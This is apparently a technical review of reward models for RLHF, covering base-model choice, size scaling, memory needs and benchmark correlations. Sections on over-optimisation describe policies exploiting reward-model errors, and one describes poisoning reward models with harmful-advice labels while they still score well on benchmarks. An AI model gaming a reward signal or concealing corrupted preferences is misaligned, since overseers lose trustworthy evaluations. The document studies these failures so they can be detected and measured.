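| 3 to 6 billion | Regression | 77.7 (Llama 3.2 3B) | 80.8 (Qwen2.5 3B) | 3.1 |
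| 3 to 6 billion | Bradley–Terry | 56.9 (Llama 3.2 3B) | 70.5 (Qwen2.5 3B) | 13.6 |
| Over 6 billion | Regression | 83.2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 88.1 (Gemma 2 9B) | 4.9 |
| Over 6 billion | Bradley–Terry | 68.7 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 76.1 (Qwen2.5 7B) | 7.4 |

The paper's reported gains of 3% to 14% all come from Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models. A RewardBench score near 80% has a sampling interval of about ±1.5 points, so even the smallest gain is probably real, although picking the best of several candidates slightly inflates it.

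The largest gain is less impressive than it looks because the groups control only loosely for model size. Gemma 2 2B has 2.6 billion parameters, while Llama 3.2 1B has 1.2 billion. Qwen2.5 1.5B is closer in size to the Llama model, and it gained 11 points with the same loss.

The Bradley–Terry scores are also erratic. Falcon3 10B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, scored 85.9% with regression and 57.7% with Bradley–Terry. Qwen2.5 0.5B beat Llama 3 8B with Bradley–Terry, by 61.6% to 60.9%, but lost by 25 points with regression. Ahrabian and colleagues saw much more overfitting and instability with Bradley–Terry, so on a dataset this small its ranking partly reflects which models trained stably rather than which can judge answers better. The regression ranking is therefore the better guide to what a base model can do. The Bradley–Terry ranking is still useful as a warning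 about training on little data, since most developers use that loss.

Ahrabian and colleagues had three annotators judge 50 RewardBench pairs that their ten best reward models most often got wrong. The majority agreed with the benchmark's label on 98% of them, so label errors are a smaller concern than the study's other limits. It used one small dataset and one benchmark, and it trained no policy. The lack of policy training matters because Malik and colleagues found that the most accurate reward models of their size don't always produce the best policies. Of the reward models of that size they tried with PPO, those built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were the most accurate, but they produced worse policies than less accurate ones that shared the policy's lineage.

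### How far through post-training the base model should be

Developers turn a pretrained model into a chat model in stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on example answers. Many developers then apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and some finish with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The Allen Institute for AI built Tulu 3 from Llama 3.1 8B and released a version from each of these stages, so researchers can train a reward model starting from any of them.

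| Base model | Ahrabian and colleagues: RewardBench, regression | Malik and colleagues: RewardBench 2, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT and DPO | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B after all three stages | 80.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 72.8 |

The raw pretrained model performed worst in both studies. In Ahrabian and colleagues' results, SFT added 11.3 points, which the paper gives as a relative gain of 15.5%. Almost all of the gain came from three sections of RewardBench, with accuracy rising from 53.7% to 70.8% on Chat Hard, from 64.7% to 84.9% on Safety, and from 79.1% to 85.8% on Reasoning. Accuracy on the ordinary Chat section barely changed because the pretrained model already scored 93.9% there.

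The studies disagree about the later stages. Ahrabian and colleagues found that accuracy fell 2.6 points after DPO and another 1.4 after reinforcement learning. Reasoning accuracy fell most, to 78.5%, which is odd because the reinforcement learning stage trained the model on maths. They point out that only 31% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs are maths and the rest are code. Malik and colleagues found no decline when they trained on 350,000 pairs. When they trained on the Tulu or Skywork pairs alone, accuracy dropped by 0.7 to 1.5 points, which is within the benchmark's sampling error.

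The amount of data is a plausible reason for the difference, since a reward model trained on 350,000 pairs depends less on the state of its base model. The Tulu results are also harder to interpret because the DPO stage used the same preference pairs on which Malik and colleagues then trained their reward models, so those base models had already been trained on the labels.

The average doesn't show some changes that a developer might care about. Between the SFT and DPO versions, accuracy on RewardBench 2's maths prompts rose from 57.9% to 62.8%, while accuracy on its safety prompts fell from 89.8% to 86.0%. Malik and colleagues conclude that the effects of a post-training stage on the chat model tend to carry over to the reward model. Their conclusion also fits the lead of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same pretraining as Tulu 3 but different post-training. On the small HelpSteer2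 dataset, it scored 6.6 points higher than the SFT version of Tulu 3 with Bradley–Terry and 1 point lower with regression.

Post-training may matter less for narrower judgements. In *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, pretrained and post-trained Qwen3 models scored within about a point of each other on held-out tasks, except at 8 billion parameters, where the pretrained model was 1.3 points behind. Much of that gap came from Belebele, a reading comprehension test. These decisions don't require knowing when to refuse or how to hold a conversation, which is much of what post-training adds. For preference pairs, a well-trained instruct model is the safer starting point, and the SFT checkpoint is also worth trying if it's available.

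### Predicting reward model quality from ordinary benchmarks

The forty-model study took about 4,500 GPU-hours, so it would help to choose a base model from benchmark results that developers already publish. Ahrabian and colleagues compared the 40 base models' scores as reward models with their results on 33 benchmarks, which cover reading, reasoning, maths, coding, safety and other skills. Many of the benchmarks had a correlation of 0.8 or more with the reward model scores. The most consistent was ANLI, which tests whether a statement follows from a passage, using questions people wrote to fool language models.

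Ahrabian and colleagues then counted how many of a benchmark's top models were also among the top reward models. Coverage at k is the number of models in both top-k lists, divided by k. If two of a benchmark's five best models are among the five best reward models, its coverage at 5 is 0.4. They discarded every benchmark with coverage below 0.4 at 5 or below 0.7 at 10. ANLI did best among the rest, but coverage near the top was still low.

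A high correlation can go with poor selection because it mostly reflects the difference between weak and strong models. The 40 regression scores run from 53.9% to 88.1%, with a standard deviation of about 8 points. A benchmark with a correlation of 0.8 leaves a typical prediction error of

8 × √(1 - 0.8²) ≈ 5 points.

The ten best reward models are within 7 points of each other. A measurement with an error of 5 points can distinguish Falcon3 1B from Gemma 2 9B, but it can't rank the top ten.

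Combining benchmarks worked better than using the most correlated single benchmark, raising coverage by an average of 18% between the top 5 and the top 10. Ahrabian and colleagues chose the combination with a regression that sets the weight of unhelpful inputs to zero. It kept five inputs: two coding tests (MBPP+ and HumanEval+), a test of recognising toxic text (ToxiGen), a test of following instructions (IFEval), and the number of parameters. These roughly mirror RewardBench's sections.

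That figure is probably optimistic, because the team chose the regression's settings by cross-validation but then fitted it to all 40 models and measured its coverage on the same 40. They also estimated what each model had seen in pretraining, using the probabilities it gave to a million documents such as books, code and encyclopedia articles. Adding these estimates cut the average error from 3.2% to 1.7%, but this fit also used only 40 models. A sensible approach is to use published benchmarks to cut a long list to about ten candidates, then train a reward model from each.

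### Newer model families

Later comparisons differ on which model family is best. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained reward models from several Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on the same 26 million preference pairs. On RewardBench 2, the reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.1%, and the one based on the newer Qwen3 8B scored 78.4%. Almost half of the difference came from prompts with precise instructions, where the scores were 66.3% and 50.0%. Reward models based on smaller models scored about the same, with 74.7% for Llama 3.2 3B and 75.5% for Qwen3 4B.

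*GRAM-R²* (2025) reports a similar result with a different kind of system, in which one model writes explanations of why an answer is better and a second learns from them. The system scored 72.6% on RM-Bench when Llama 3.1 8B wrote the explanations and 69.3% when Qwen3 8B did. However, the second model was always Llama 3.1 8B, which may learn more easily from explanations written by a model from its own family.

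Reward models with similar average accuracy can have different strengths. With both datasets, Malik and colleagues' reward models from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 73.3% and 72.8%. The Qwen model was better on maths (71.6% to 61.7%), where it also beat a reward model from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The Llama model was better on safety (89.6% to 79.8%) and on spotting answers that drift off the question (90.7% to 81.4%). The Qwen version without post-training already had the advantage in maths, at 68.3%.

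*BaseReward* (2025) found a similar trade-off in reward models that also judge images. Qwen-VL models generally did better on benchmarks with images, while InternVL models generally did better on text benchmarks. Text-only Qwen models trained on the same text did even better on the text benchmarks.

### Values inherited from the base model

Validation pairs only test preferences that the labels cover. For other preferences, a reward model depends on what it learned earlier, much of which comes from its base model.

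Reward models can inherit a preference for their base model's style. Malik and colleagues collected answers from eight language models to 977 prompts and had their reward models rank them. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model's family higher than other reward models did. The preference was slight but statistically significant, and it held whichever dataset the reward models had trained on.

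Others concern values. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models from RewardBench, six built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2. The models scored single-word answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half of the prompts asked about the worst thing instead. The researchers sorted the words with a dictionary that psychologists had validated for two groups of values: agency, which covers individual goals such as freedom and success, and communion, which covers relationships such as love and friendship.

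The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma ones did. On average, a Gemma reward model's ten highest-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words, while a Llama reward model's included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. For prompts about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. Three of the four Gemma models had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama models had more than 8 billion, so size may explain some of the difference.

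The base models' own word probabilities made that explanation less likely. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty raises the probability of high-reward answers by an amount that depends on the reward, so the difference between two models' log-probabilities acts like a reward that would turn one into the other. Christian and colleagues scored each word by

½(p + q) × (log q - log p),

where p is its probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. The first factor removes words that neither model would say. A word with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a large log ratio of 6.9, but its score is almost zero. If Gemma gives "Love" a probability of 0.6 and Llama gives it 0.2, the score is 0.4 × -1.1, or -0.44.

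In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score among more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 instruct models, and the gap mostly grew with model size. The pretrained versions of the two small models showed the same split, so it existed before post-training.

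Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from these two small models with the same data, loss and settings. The gap narrowed over the first third of training on Skywork's 77,000 pairs and then stopped narrowing. With a second dataset, it took about 100,000 pairs to remove most of the difference between Llama and Gemma. A reward model from Qwen2.5 3B leaned even further towards communion than Gemma's, and 100,000 pairs did not close its gap.

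One-word answers to questions about the greatest thing are very different from the answers a policy writes, and Christian and colleagues trained no policy to see whether the lean carries over. They did find similar patterns in earlier searches for longer high-scoring answers. Their result is still a reason to check, because all ten reward models scored near the top of a benchmark that did not show the difference.

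A reward model's accuracy can also stay high after much more serious changes. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026), two Skywork reward models were trained on 1,000 further pairs whose labels favoured harmful medical or financial advice. Before this, neither model scored the harmful answer higher in any of the test pairs. Afterwards, the Llama-based model did so in 86% to 97% of pairs from seven other areas of advice, such as law and home safety. Its RewardBench 2 score fell from 83.8% to 79.0% after the financial pairs and to 78.5% after the medical ones, but both corrupted versions still scored higher than the original Qwen3-based model (77.9%). Their safety accuracy fell further, by 6.6 and 11.0 points, but it was still at least 85%, which would not have alarmed anyone who had not seen the original score.

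Direct checks take little compute by comparison. Scoring the 263 agency and communion words on all 54 prompts takes 14,202 passes through a reward model, as many as validating it on 7,101 pairs, and each answer is only one word long. Puri and Prakash detected the preference for harmful advice with 799 pairs. A developer can run both tests on every candidate that reaches the final comparison, and on any reward model downloaded from a public site.

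## How the size of a reward model affects its accuracy and the policy

Within a model family, a larger reward model usually ranks validation pairs more accurately. The gains in policy quality have been smaller, and most of them are in maths and other reasoning.

### Accuracy gained per doubling

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts. Doubling the parameters raised validation accuracy by about 1.8 points, and doubling the data raised it by about 1.1 points.

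At these rates, moving from the smallest model to the largest (6.3 doublings) adds about 11 points of accuracy, and moving from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons adds about 3. Tripling the data adds roughly as much accuracy as doubling the model's size. A developer pays for labels once, but a larger reward model takes up more memory in every PPO run.

Accuracy rose at a similar rate on news articles, which the reward models had not seen in training. A model with 1.3 billion parameters agreed with labellers on 62.4% of pairs and one with 6.7 billion on 66.5%, a gain of about 1.7 points each time the size doubled. Two labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. By the earlier calculation, that puts the maximum accuracy between 67% and 79%, so the trend has to flatten at some larger size.

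The larger reward model also made fewer mistakes of some kinds. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped who did what in a summary, the smaller model missed the error 7.1% of the time and the larger one 2.8%. The larger model was still biased towards longer summaries. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher in 62.6% of cases, while other people chose it in 76.4%.

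In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained seven reward models on about 140,000 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The models had from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times larger than the one before. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size and of dataset size. This trend was cleaner for helpfulness or harmlessness alone than for the two mixed, and other data, including the Reddit summaries, gave more complicated patterns. The gain per doubling therefore depends on the dataset, and a developer can estimate it by training two or three small models on that dataset.

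Larger models were also better at learning conflicting goals together. A reward model that Bai and colleagues trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and vice versa. When trained on a mixture of both, larger models were more accurate on each, and their accuracy depended less on the proportions of the mixture. This is useful to a developer who doesn't know the right proportions in advance.

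### Whether better data can replace parameters

Those experiments used at most 140,000 comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* trained reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 26 million pairs, with as much effort spent on the quality of the labels as on their number.

People first verified the labels on a small set of pairs, with help from search engines and language models. The team then trained a reward model, found the verified pairs that it got wrong, and retrieved eight similar unverified pairs for each mistake. They retrieved fewer for pairs that it got right, depending on the model's confidence. Language models labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples. After eight rounds, the team had about a million pairs. They then used the best reward model from this stage and one trained only on human-verified labels to help select pairs from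 a pool of tens of millions.

The team compared the results with those of older reward models on seven benchmarks, including RewardBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. Its RewardBench 2 figures differ slightly from those Malik and colleagues measured.

| Reward model | Parameters | Average of seven benchmarks | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 70.9 | 61.3 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 75.2 | 68.3 |
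| Skywork V2, Qwen3 | 4 billion | 77.8 | 75.5 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 | 8 billion | 79.3 | 78.2 |
| Skywork's first series, Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 69.1 | 71.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron | 70 billion | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 73.8 | 76.5 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model has one fortieth of INF-ORM's parameters but beat it on average and on five of the seven benchmarks. However, it scored 8 points lower on RewardBench 2 and 5 points lower on RewardBench. The 4-billion-parameter model came within a point of INF-ORM on RewardBench 2 and was 4 points ahead on average, so it is a better example of a small model matching a large one.

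Within the new series, the average still rose with model size, but by less per doubling as the models got larger. It rose by about 2.9 points per doubling from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, 2.1 from 1.7 to 4 billion, and 1.5 from 4 to 8 billion. The series has no 70-billion-parameter model, so the table doesn't show how much a model that large would gain from the same 26 million pairs.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained large models on a dataset of roughly that size in *WorldPM*. They took about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as preferred. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters for one epoch and measured the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets. The effect of more data and more parameters depended on the kind of test.

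- On adversarial tests, where the worse answer contains a planted error or answers a different question, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size.
- On objective tests, which have a correct answer in areas such as maths, code or science, the larger models improved with more data on more of the test sets. The smaller models improved little or not at all.
- On subjective tests, where the label records what some people or an AI judge liked, neither more data nor more parameters produced a clear trend.

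Wang and colleagues attribute the subjective results to style. Their larger models were more neutral about length and formatting, but some of the subjective labels favour long or elaborate answers, so a larger model can lose points by judging content more fairly. Label noise may also contribute, because a model near the accuracy ceiling has little left to gain.

The source of the training data mattered as much as model size. When the team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites, it scored 84.4% on RewardBench with StackExchange data, 77.0% with Reddit data and 69.0% with Quora data. At the rate Stiennon and colleagues measured, closing a 15-point gap through size alone would take more than eight doublings. The comparison is rough because the tests differ, but it suggests that a developer should try better data before a bigger model.

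Wang and colleagues trained models on forum votes, then fine-tuned them on 7,000, 100,000 or 800,000 human-labelled pairs. Training on votes first helped most when human-labelled data were scarce, with gains of over 10% on some subtasks.

### Size and over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues used their gold model to measure how the size of a reward model affects over-optimisation. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the same 90,000 pairs, then used each one to train a policy with 1.2 billion parameters and no KL penalty. They also tried two smaller reward models but excluded them because their accuracy was close to chance.

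For PPO, the gold reward followed a different curve from the one for best-of-n sampling:

R(d) = d(α - β log d),

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence and R is the gain over the starting policy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β - 1), where the gold reward is β × e^(α/β - 1). It returns to its starting value at d = e^(α/β).

With PPO, α was nearly the same for every reward model, while β fell smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, as the reward model's parameter count grew. With best-of-n sampling, both constants changed smoothly with size. Two invented reward models, both with α = 1, illustrate the effect of a smaller β under PPO. The small one has β = 0.5 and the larger one has β = 0.4.

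| KL divergence | d | Gold reward, β = 0.5 | Gold reward, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.98 | 1.78 |
| 100 | 10 | -1.51 | 0.79 |

The gold reward peaks at 1.36 with the small reward model, at a KL divergence of 7.4, and at 1.79 with the larger one, at a KL divergence of 20. At a KL divergence of 1, the size of the reward model makes no difference. A larger reward model therefore helps little if a developer stops PPO early, but helps more if they train for longer.

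The exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall it describes. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold near the start of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to results from DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The formula fitted well, but so did a simple quadratic in d.

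Gao and colleagues also suggest why β falls. Suppose a reward model's score is the gold reward plus a random error. Choosing high-scoring answers then partly means choosing answers whose errors raise the score. If the errors vary as much as the gold reward does, and both follow a bell curve, the gold reward rises only half as much as the score. This slows the growth of the gold reward but can't make it fall. The gold reward falls only if the reward model is less accurate on the unusual answers that optimisation finds, and larger reward models seem to lose less accuracy on these answers.

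One of their examples shows a small reward model (12 million parameters) failing in this way on a prompt that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 answers, it picked "A sponge", which it scored 0.23 and which had a gold reward of 0.48. From 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored 0.90 and which had a gold reward of -0.34. Results on a single prompt are erratic, and with 30,000 answers the gold reward of the chosen one was back up to 0.55. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

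More data also raised the gold reward, but only above a minimum amount. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size stayed close to 0.693, the loss from guessing. Averaged over sizes, the validation loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 pairs, 0.684 after four passes through them, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different pairs. Above about 2,000 comparisons, larger reward models generally improved faster.

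Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more training data. If so, a developer could use a smaller reward model and make up for it with more labelled data. But the validation pairs in the study came from the same kind of policy that was later optimised, and the pairs in a public benchmark may not.

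Bai and colleagues tested reward model robustness using human labels, without a gold model. They split their comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, ran PPO against the first, and scored the policy with both. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the first reward model scored the policy higher than the second did. With 52-billion-parameter models, the scores separated after about 150,000 training samples.

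They concluded that larger reward models are more robust. When each policy trained against a reward model of its own size, the small policies eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter reward model. However, almost all the comparisons contained answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so small policies' answers were unfamiliar to the reward models, and some of the small runs became unstable. Two reward models trained on halves of one dataset can also share flaws, so their scores could agree even as quality fell.

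### How far more data extends the peak

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and trained each size of reward model on between 600 and 300,000 pairs. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the n at which best-of-n sampling gave the highest gold reward.

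At all three sizes, this peak gold reward rose almost linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of training pairs. For the smallest model, a linear fit against √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. The pattern also held when a third of the labels differed from the gold model's choice.

This growth is very slow. Going from 600 pairs to 300,000 takes nine doublings, and a tenth doubling would add only about 10% as much as the first nine combined. A larger reward model showed the same pattern.

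The theory behind the formula treats training as picking the best of many random draws. If the gold rewards of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of n answers is on average about σ√(2 log n) above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they can't support a much better choice than the best of those. If only a share p of the answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

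σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The KL divergence K sets another limit, σ√(2K), and the lower limit applies. Optimising much beyond K ≈ log(pM) therefore can't raise the gold reward and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many pairs increase the useful KL divergence by only log 10, or about 2.3.

Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling and an idealised version of reinforcement learning that gives more weight to higher-scoring sampled answers, and both followed the same pattern. They did not run PPO, and their limit on KL divergence is a theoretical guide. A real PPO run may need more KL divergence for the same gain. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more of it than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold reward.

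### What a larger reward model does for the trained policy

Ivison and colleagues used PPO to train the 13-billion-parameter version of Tulu 2, a chat model based on Llama 2, and tested the resulting policies on ordinary benchmarks. They trained the reward models from the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 2. At each size, they trained one reward model on UltraFeedback alone and another on a mixture of UltraFeedback and five other datasets.

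The table also shows the result of best-of-n sampling with 16 answers from the policy before PPO. GSM is a test of school maths problems. The two averages cover different sets of tests, so they can be compared only within a column.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | GSM after PPO | Policy average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
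| 13 billion, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70 billion, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70 billion, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The policy's average was 56.8 before PPO, and PPO with each reward model raised it. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on the mixture instead of UltraFeedback raised its RewardBench score by 18.8 points but lowered the policy's average by 0.6. The best policy came from the 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, which scored 6.2 points lower on RewardBench than the 13-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture.

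Larger reward models had a clearer advantage in best-of-n sampling, where both large models beat both small ones. Little of that advantage carried over to the policies trained with PPO. With UltraFeedback data, the larger reward model was 4.2 points better at picking answers, but the policy trained with it was only 0.6 points better.

Most of that 0.6 came from maths. The average weights six categories equally, and GSM is one of two tests in the reasoning category, so its 5-point rise adds about 0.4 to the average. This is weak evidence on its own because the test seems to be small. All the GSM scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 problems, and with that many problems a score near 55% would have a confidence interval of about ±7 points.

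Other runs support the idea that a larger reward model improves the policy. When Ivison and colleagues repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, replacing an 8-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the reasoning score from 57.0 to 60.8 and the average score from 64.9 to 65.8. When they ran PPO on GSM's training questions, both 70-billion-parameter reward models considerably improved the 13-billion-parameter policy's maths, and the best run raised its score from 46% to 62%.

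Even the 70-billion-parameter reward model wasn't reliable on every kind of prompt. When it was used with the Llama 3 policy, adding more maths and code prompts to PPO cut the average from 65.8 to 58.9, lower than the 61.3 before PPO. The same change lowered the Tulu 2 policy's average by only 0.4 points.

A larger reward model also made PPO easier to tune. With the 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, PPO was less sensitive to the KL penalty and still worked well with a small one. This fits the later peak that Gao and colleagues found for larger reward models.

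*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters, trained on essentially the same data. The policy was GLM4-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Zhipu AI. At each PPO step, it wrote 4 or 16 answers to every prompt. The tests below cover competition maths (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), programming (LiveCodeBench), school maths (GSM8K) and general knowledge (MMLU).

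| Reward model and answers per prompt | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| 9 billion, 4 answers | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| 32 billion, 4 answers | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 70.4 | 53.5 |
| 9 billion, 16 answers | 52.8 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 85.5 | 71.1 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion, 16 answers | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 87.2 | 69.4 | 53.6 |

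The larger reward model gave better results on all four reasoning tests, whether the policy generated 4 answers or 16. Its average advantage fell from 1.2 points with 4 answers to 0.6 with 16, so a developer who can't fit a larger reward model can recover some of the difference by sampling more answers.

The MMLU score was lower with the larger reward model. This may not be a general effect, because the larger reward model gave the higher score (72.0% against 70.3% with 4 answers) with GRPO, a variant of PPO that doesn't need a value model. On AlignBench, a test of Chinese chat answers, the smaller reward model was clearly better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one overfitted the noise in human preferences.

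As in the Tulu 2 experiments, the larger reward model helped the policies less than it helped best-of-n sampling. Hou and colleagues also found that, for the same total number of answers, adding new prompts improved a maths reward model more than adding answers to existing prompts. This may partly explain why the extra data helped in Aouad and colleagues' experiment, since they enlarged their dataset by adding prompts.

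As in *WorldPM*, adding parameters improved a reward model's ability to recognise correct answers in maths, code and science much more than its ability to match people's tastes. The policies improved in the same areas. But developers can often use rule-based rewards instead of a reward model for maths and code, and a larger reward model that scores only open-ended chat will probably help less than the averages in these tables suggest.

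### When the policy is larger than the reward model

Gao and colleagues tested whether a larger policy exploits a small reward model faster. They trained policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a 12-million-parameter reward model, and then against one with 3 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training. Both policies reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward was nearly the same for both.

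Hou and colleagues also found smaller gains for larger policies. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. A larger policy already solves more of the problems, so it has less room to improve. The reward model's mistakes may also contribute, since they matter more once the easy improvements are gone.

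These experiments give no reason to make the reward model as large as the policy. However, Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, and they warn that their formulas may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate the reward model. They considered their larger policy, a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, too weak to do this. Current policies are far more capable, so the finding that policy size doesn't affect over-optimisation may not apply to them.

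## Fitting a reward model into memory alongside PPO

The reward model shares GPU memory with the three other networks in PPO. PPO trains two of the four, and a network in training takes about eight times as much memory as a frozen one of the same size.

### Memory per parameter

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in mixed precision, as most developers do. The GPU computes with 16-bit weights, while the training code keeps a 32-bit master copy because 16-bit rounding would often erase the small weight updates. The optimiser, Adam, stores two more numbers for each parameter, a running average of its gradient and another of its squared gradient.

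| Stored for each parameter | Bytes in training | Bytes when frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weight | 2 | 2 |
| 16-bit gradient | 2 | 0 |
| 32-bit master copy | 4 | 0 |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 2 |

For a policy with P billion parameters, a reward model with R billion and a value model with V billion, PPO needs

18P + 2R + 16V

gigabytes. The 18 covers the policy (16) and the reference model (2), which has the same size. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the formula gives these totals in gigabytes.

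| Reward model and value model | Policy | Reference model | Reward model | Value model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 7 billion | 112 | 14 | 14 | 112 | 252 |
| Reward model 70 billion, value model 7 billion | 112 | 14 | 140 | 112 | 378 |
| Both 70 billion | 112 | 14 | 140 | 1,120 | 1,386 |

Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one adds 126 GB. Enlarging the value model to match adds another 1,008 GB, eight times as much. On GPUs with 80 GB of memory, the minimum number of GPUs rises from 4 to 5 with the larger reward model, and to 18 when the value model is enlarged too.

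The value model usually starts as a copy of the reward model, so developers often enlarge both together. A developer who wants a smaller value model can train a second, smaller reward model on the same preference pairs and copy that instead.

Copying the reward model can also bias the value model. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that research on VC-PPO, a version of PPO for long reasoning, traced part of PPO's difficulties to this inherited bias. One likely reason is that a reward model learns to score only finished answers, while a value model has to make a prediction after every token.

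### Activations, caches and duplicate copies

The formula leaves out memory that depends on the length and number of answers. While the policy writes an answer, it caches two vectors per layer for each token so far, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole answer at every step. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so in 16-bit precision the cache takes about 0.5 MB per token, or 34 GB for 64 answers of 1,000 tokens.

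The training code can delete this cache before the update, but the update needs memory for activations, the intermediate results in each layer. The code must keep them for every token until it has computed the gradients. Frozen networks need no gradients, so their activations take up little memory.

In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) measured the memory PPO uses for networks and activations. They used four 7-billion-parameter Llama networks on eight 80 GB GPUs, with each GPU processing one 800-token sequence at a time. Ordinary PPO didn't fit in memory, so they estimated its needs by scaling up measurements from a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Each GPU would have needed about 112 GB for the networks and 101 GB for activations, for a total of 220 GB including some other data.

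Eight GPUs would therefore need about 1,760 GB, seven times the 252 GB in the table. Much of the difference comes from duplication. Each GPU had its own copy of all four networks to process its own answers, and the GPUs split only the master copies and Adam's averages. Four sets of weights (56 GB), two sets of gradients (28 GB) and an eighth of the master copies and averages (21 GB) make 105 GB per GPU, close to the estimate of 112 GB.

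Also splitting the weights across GPUs removes the duplication, but it can waste memory in another way. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Alleviating Memory Consumption in RLHF for LLMs*, profiled PPO in two open training frameworks, DeepSpeed-Chat and ColossalChat. The software keeps the memory blocks a network has finished with for later use, but generation and scoring leave many blocks of sizes that the update can't reuse. In one DeepSpeed-Chat run with every memory-saving option on, the process reserved up to 11.8 GB, although its data never took more than 5.4 GB.

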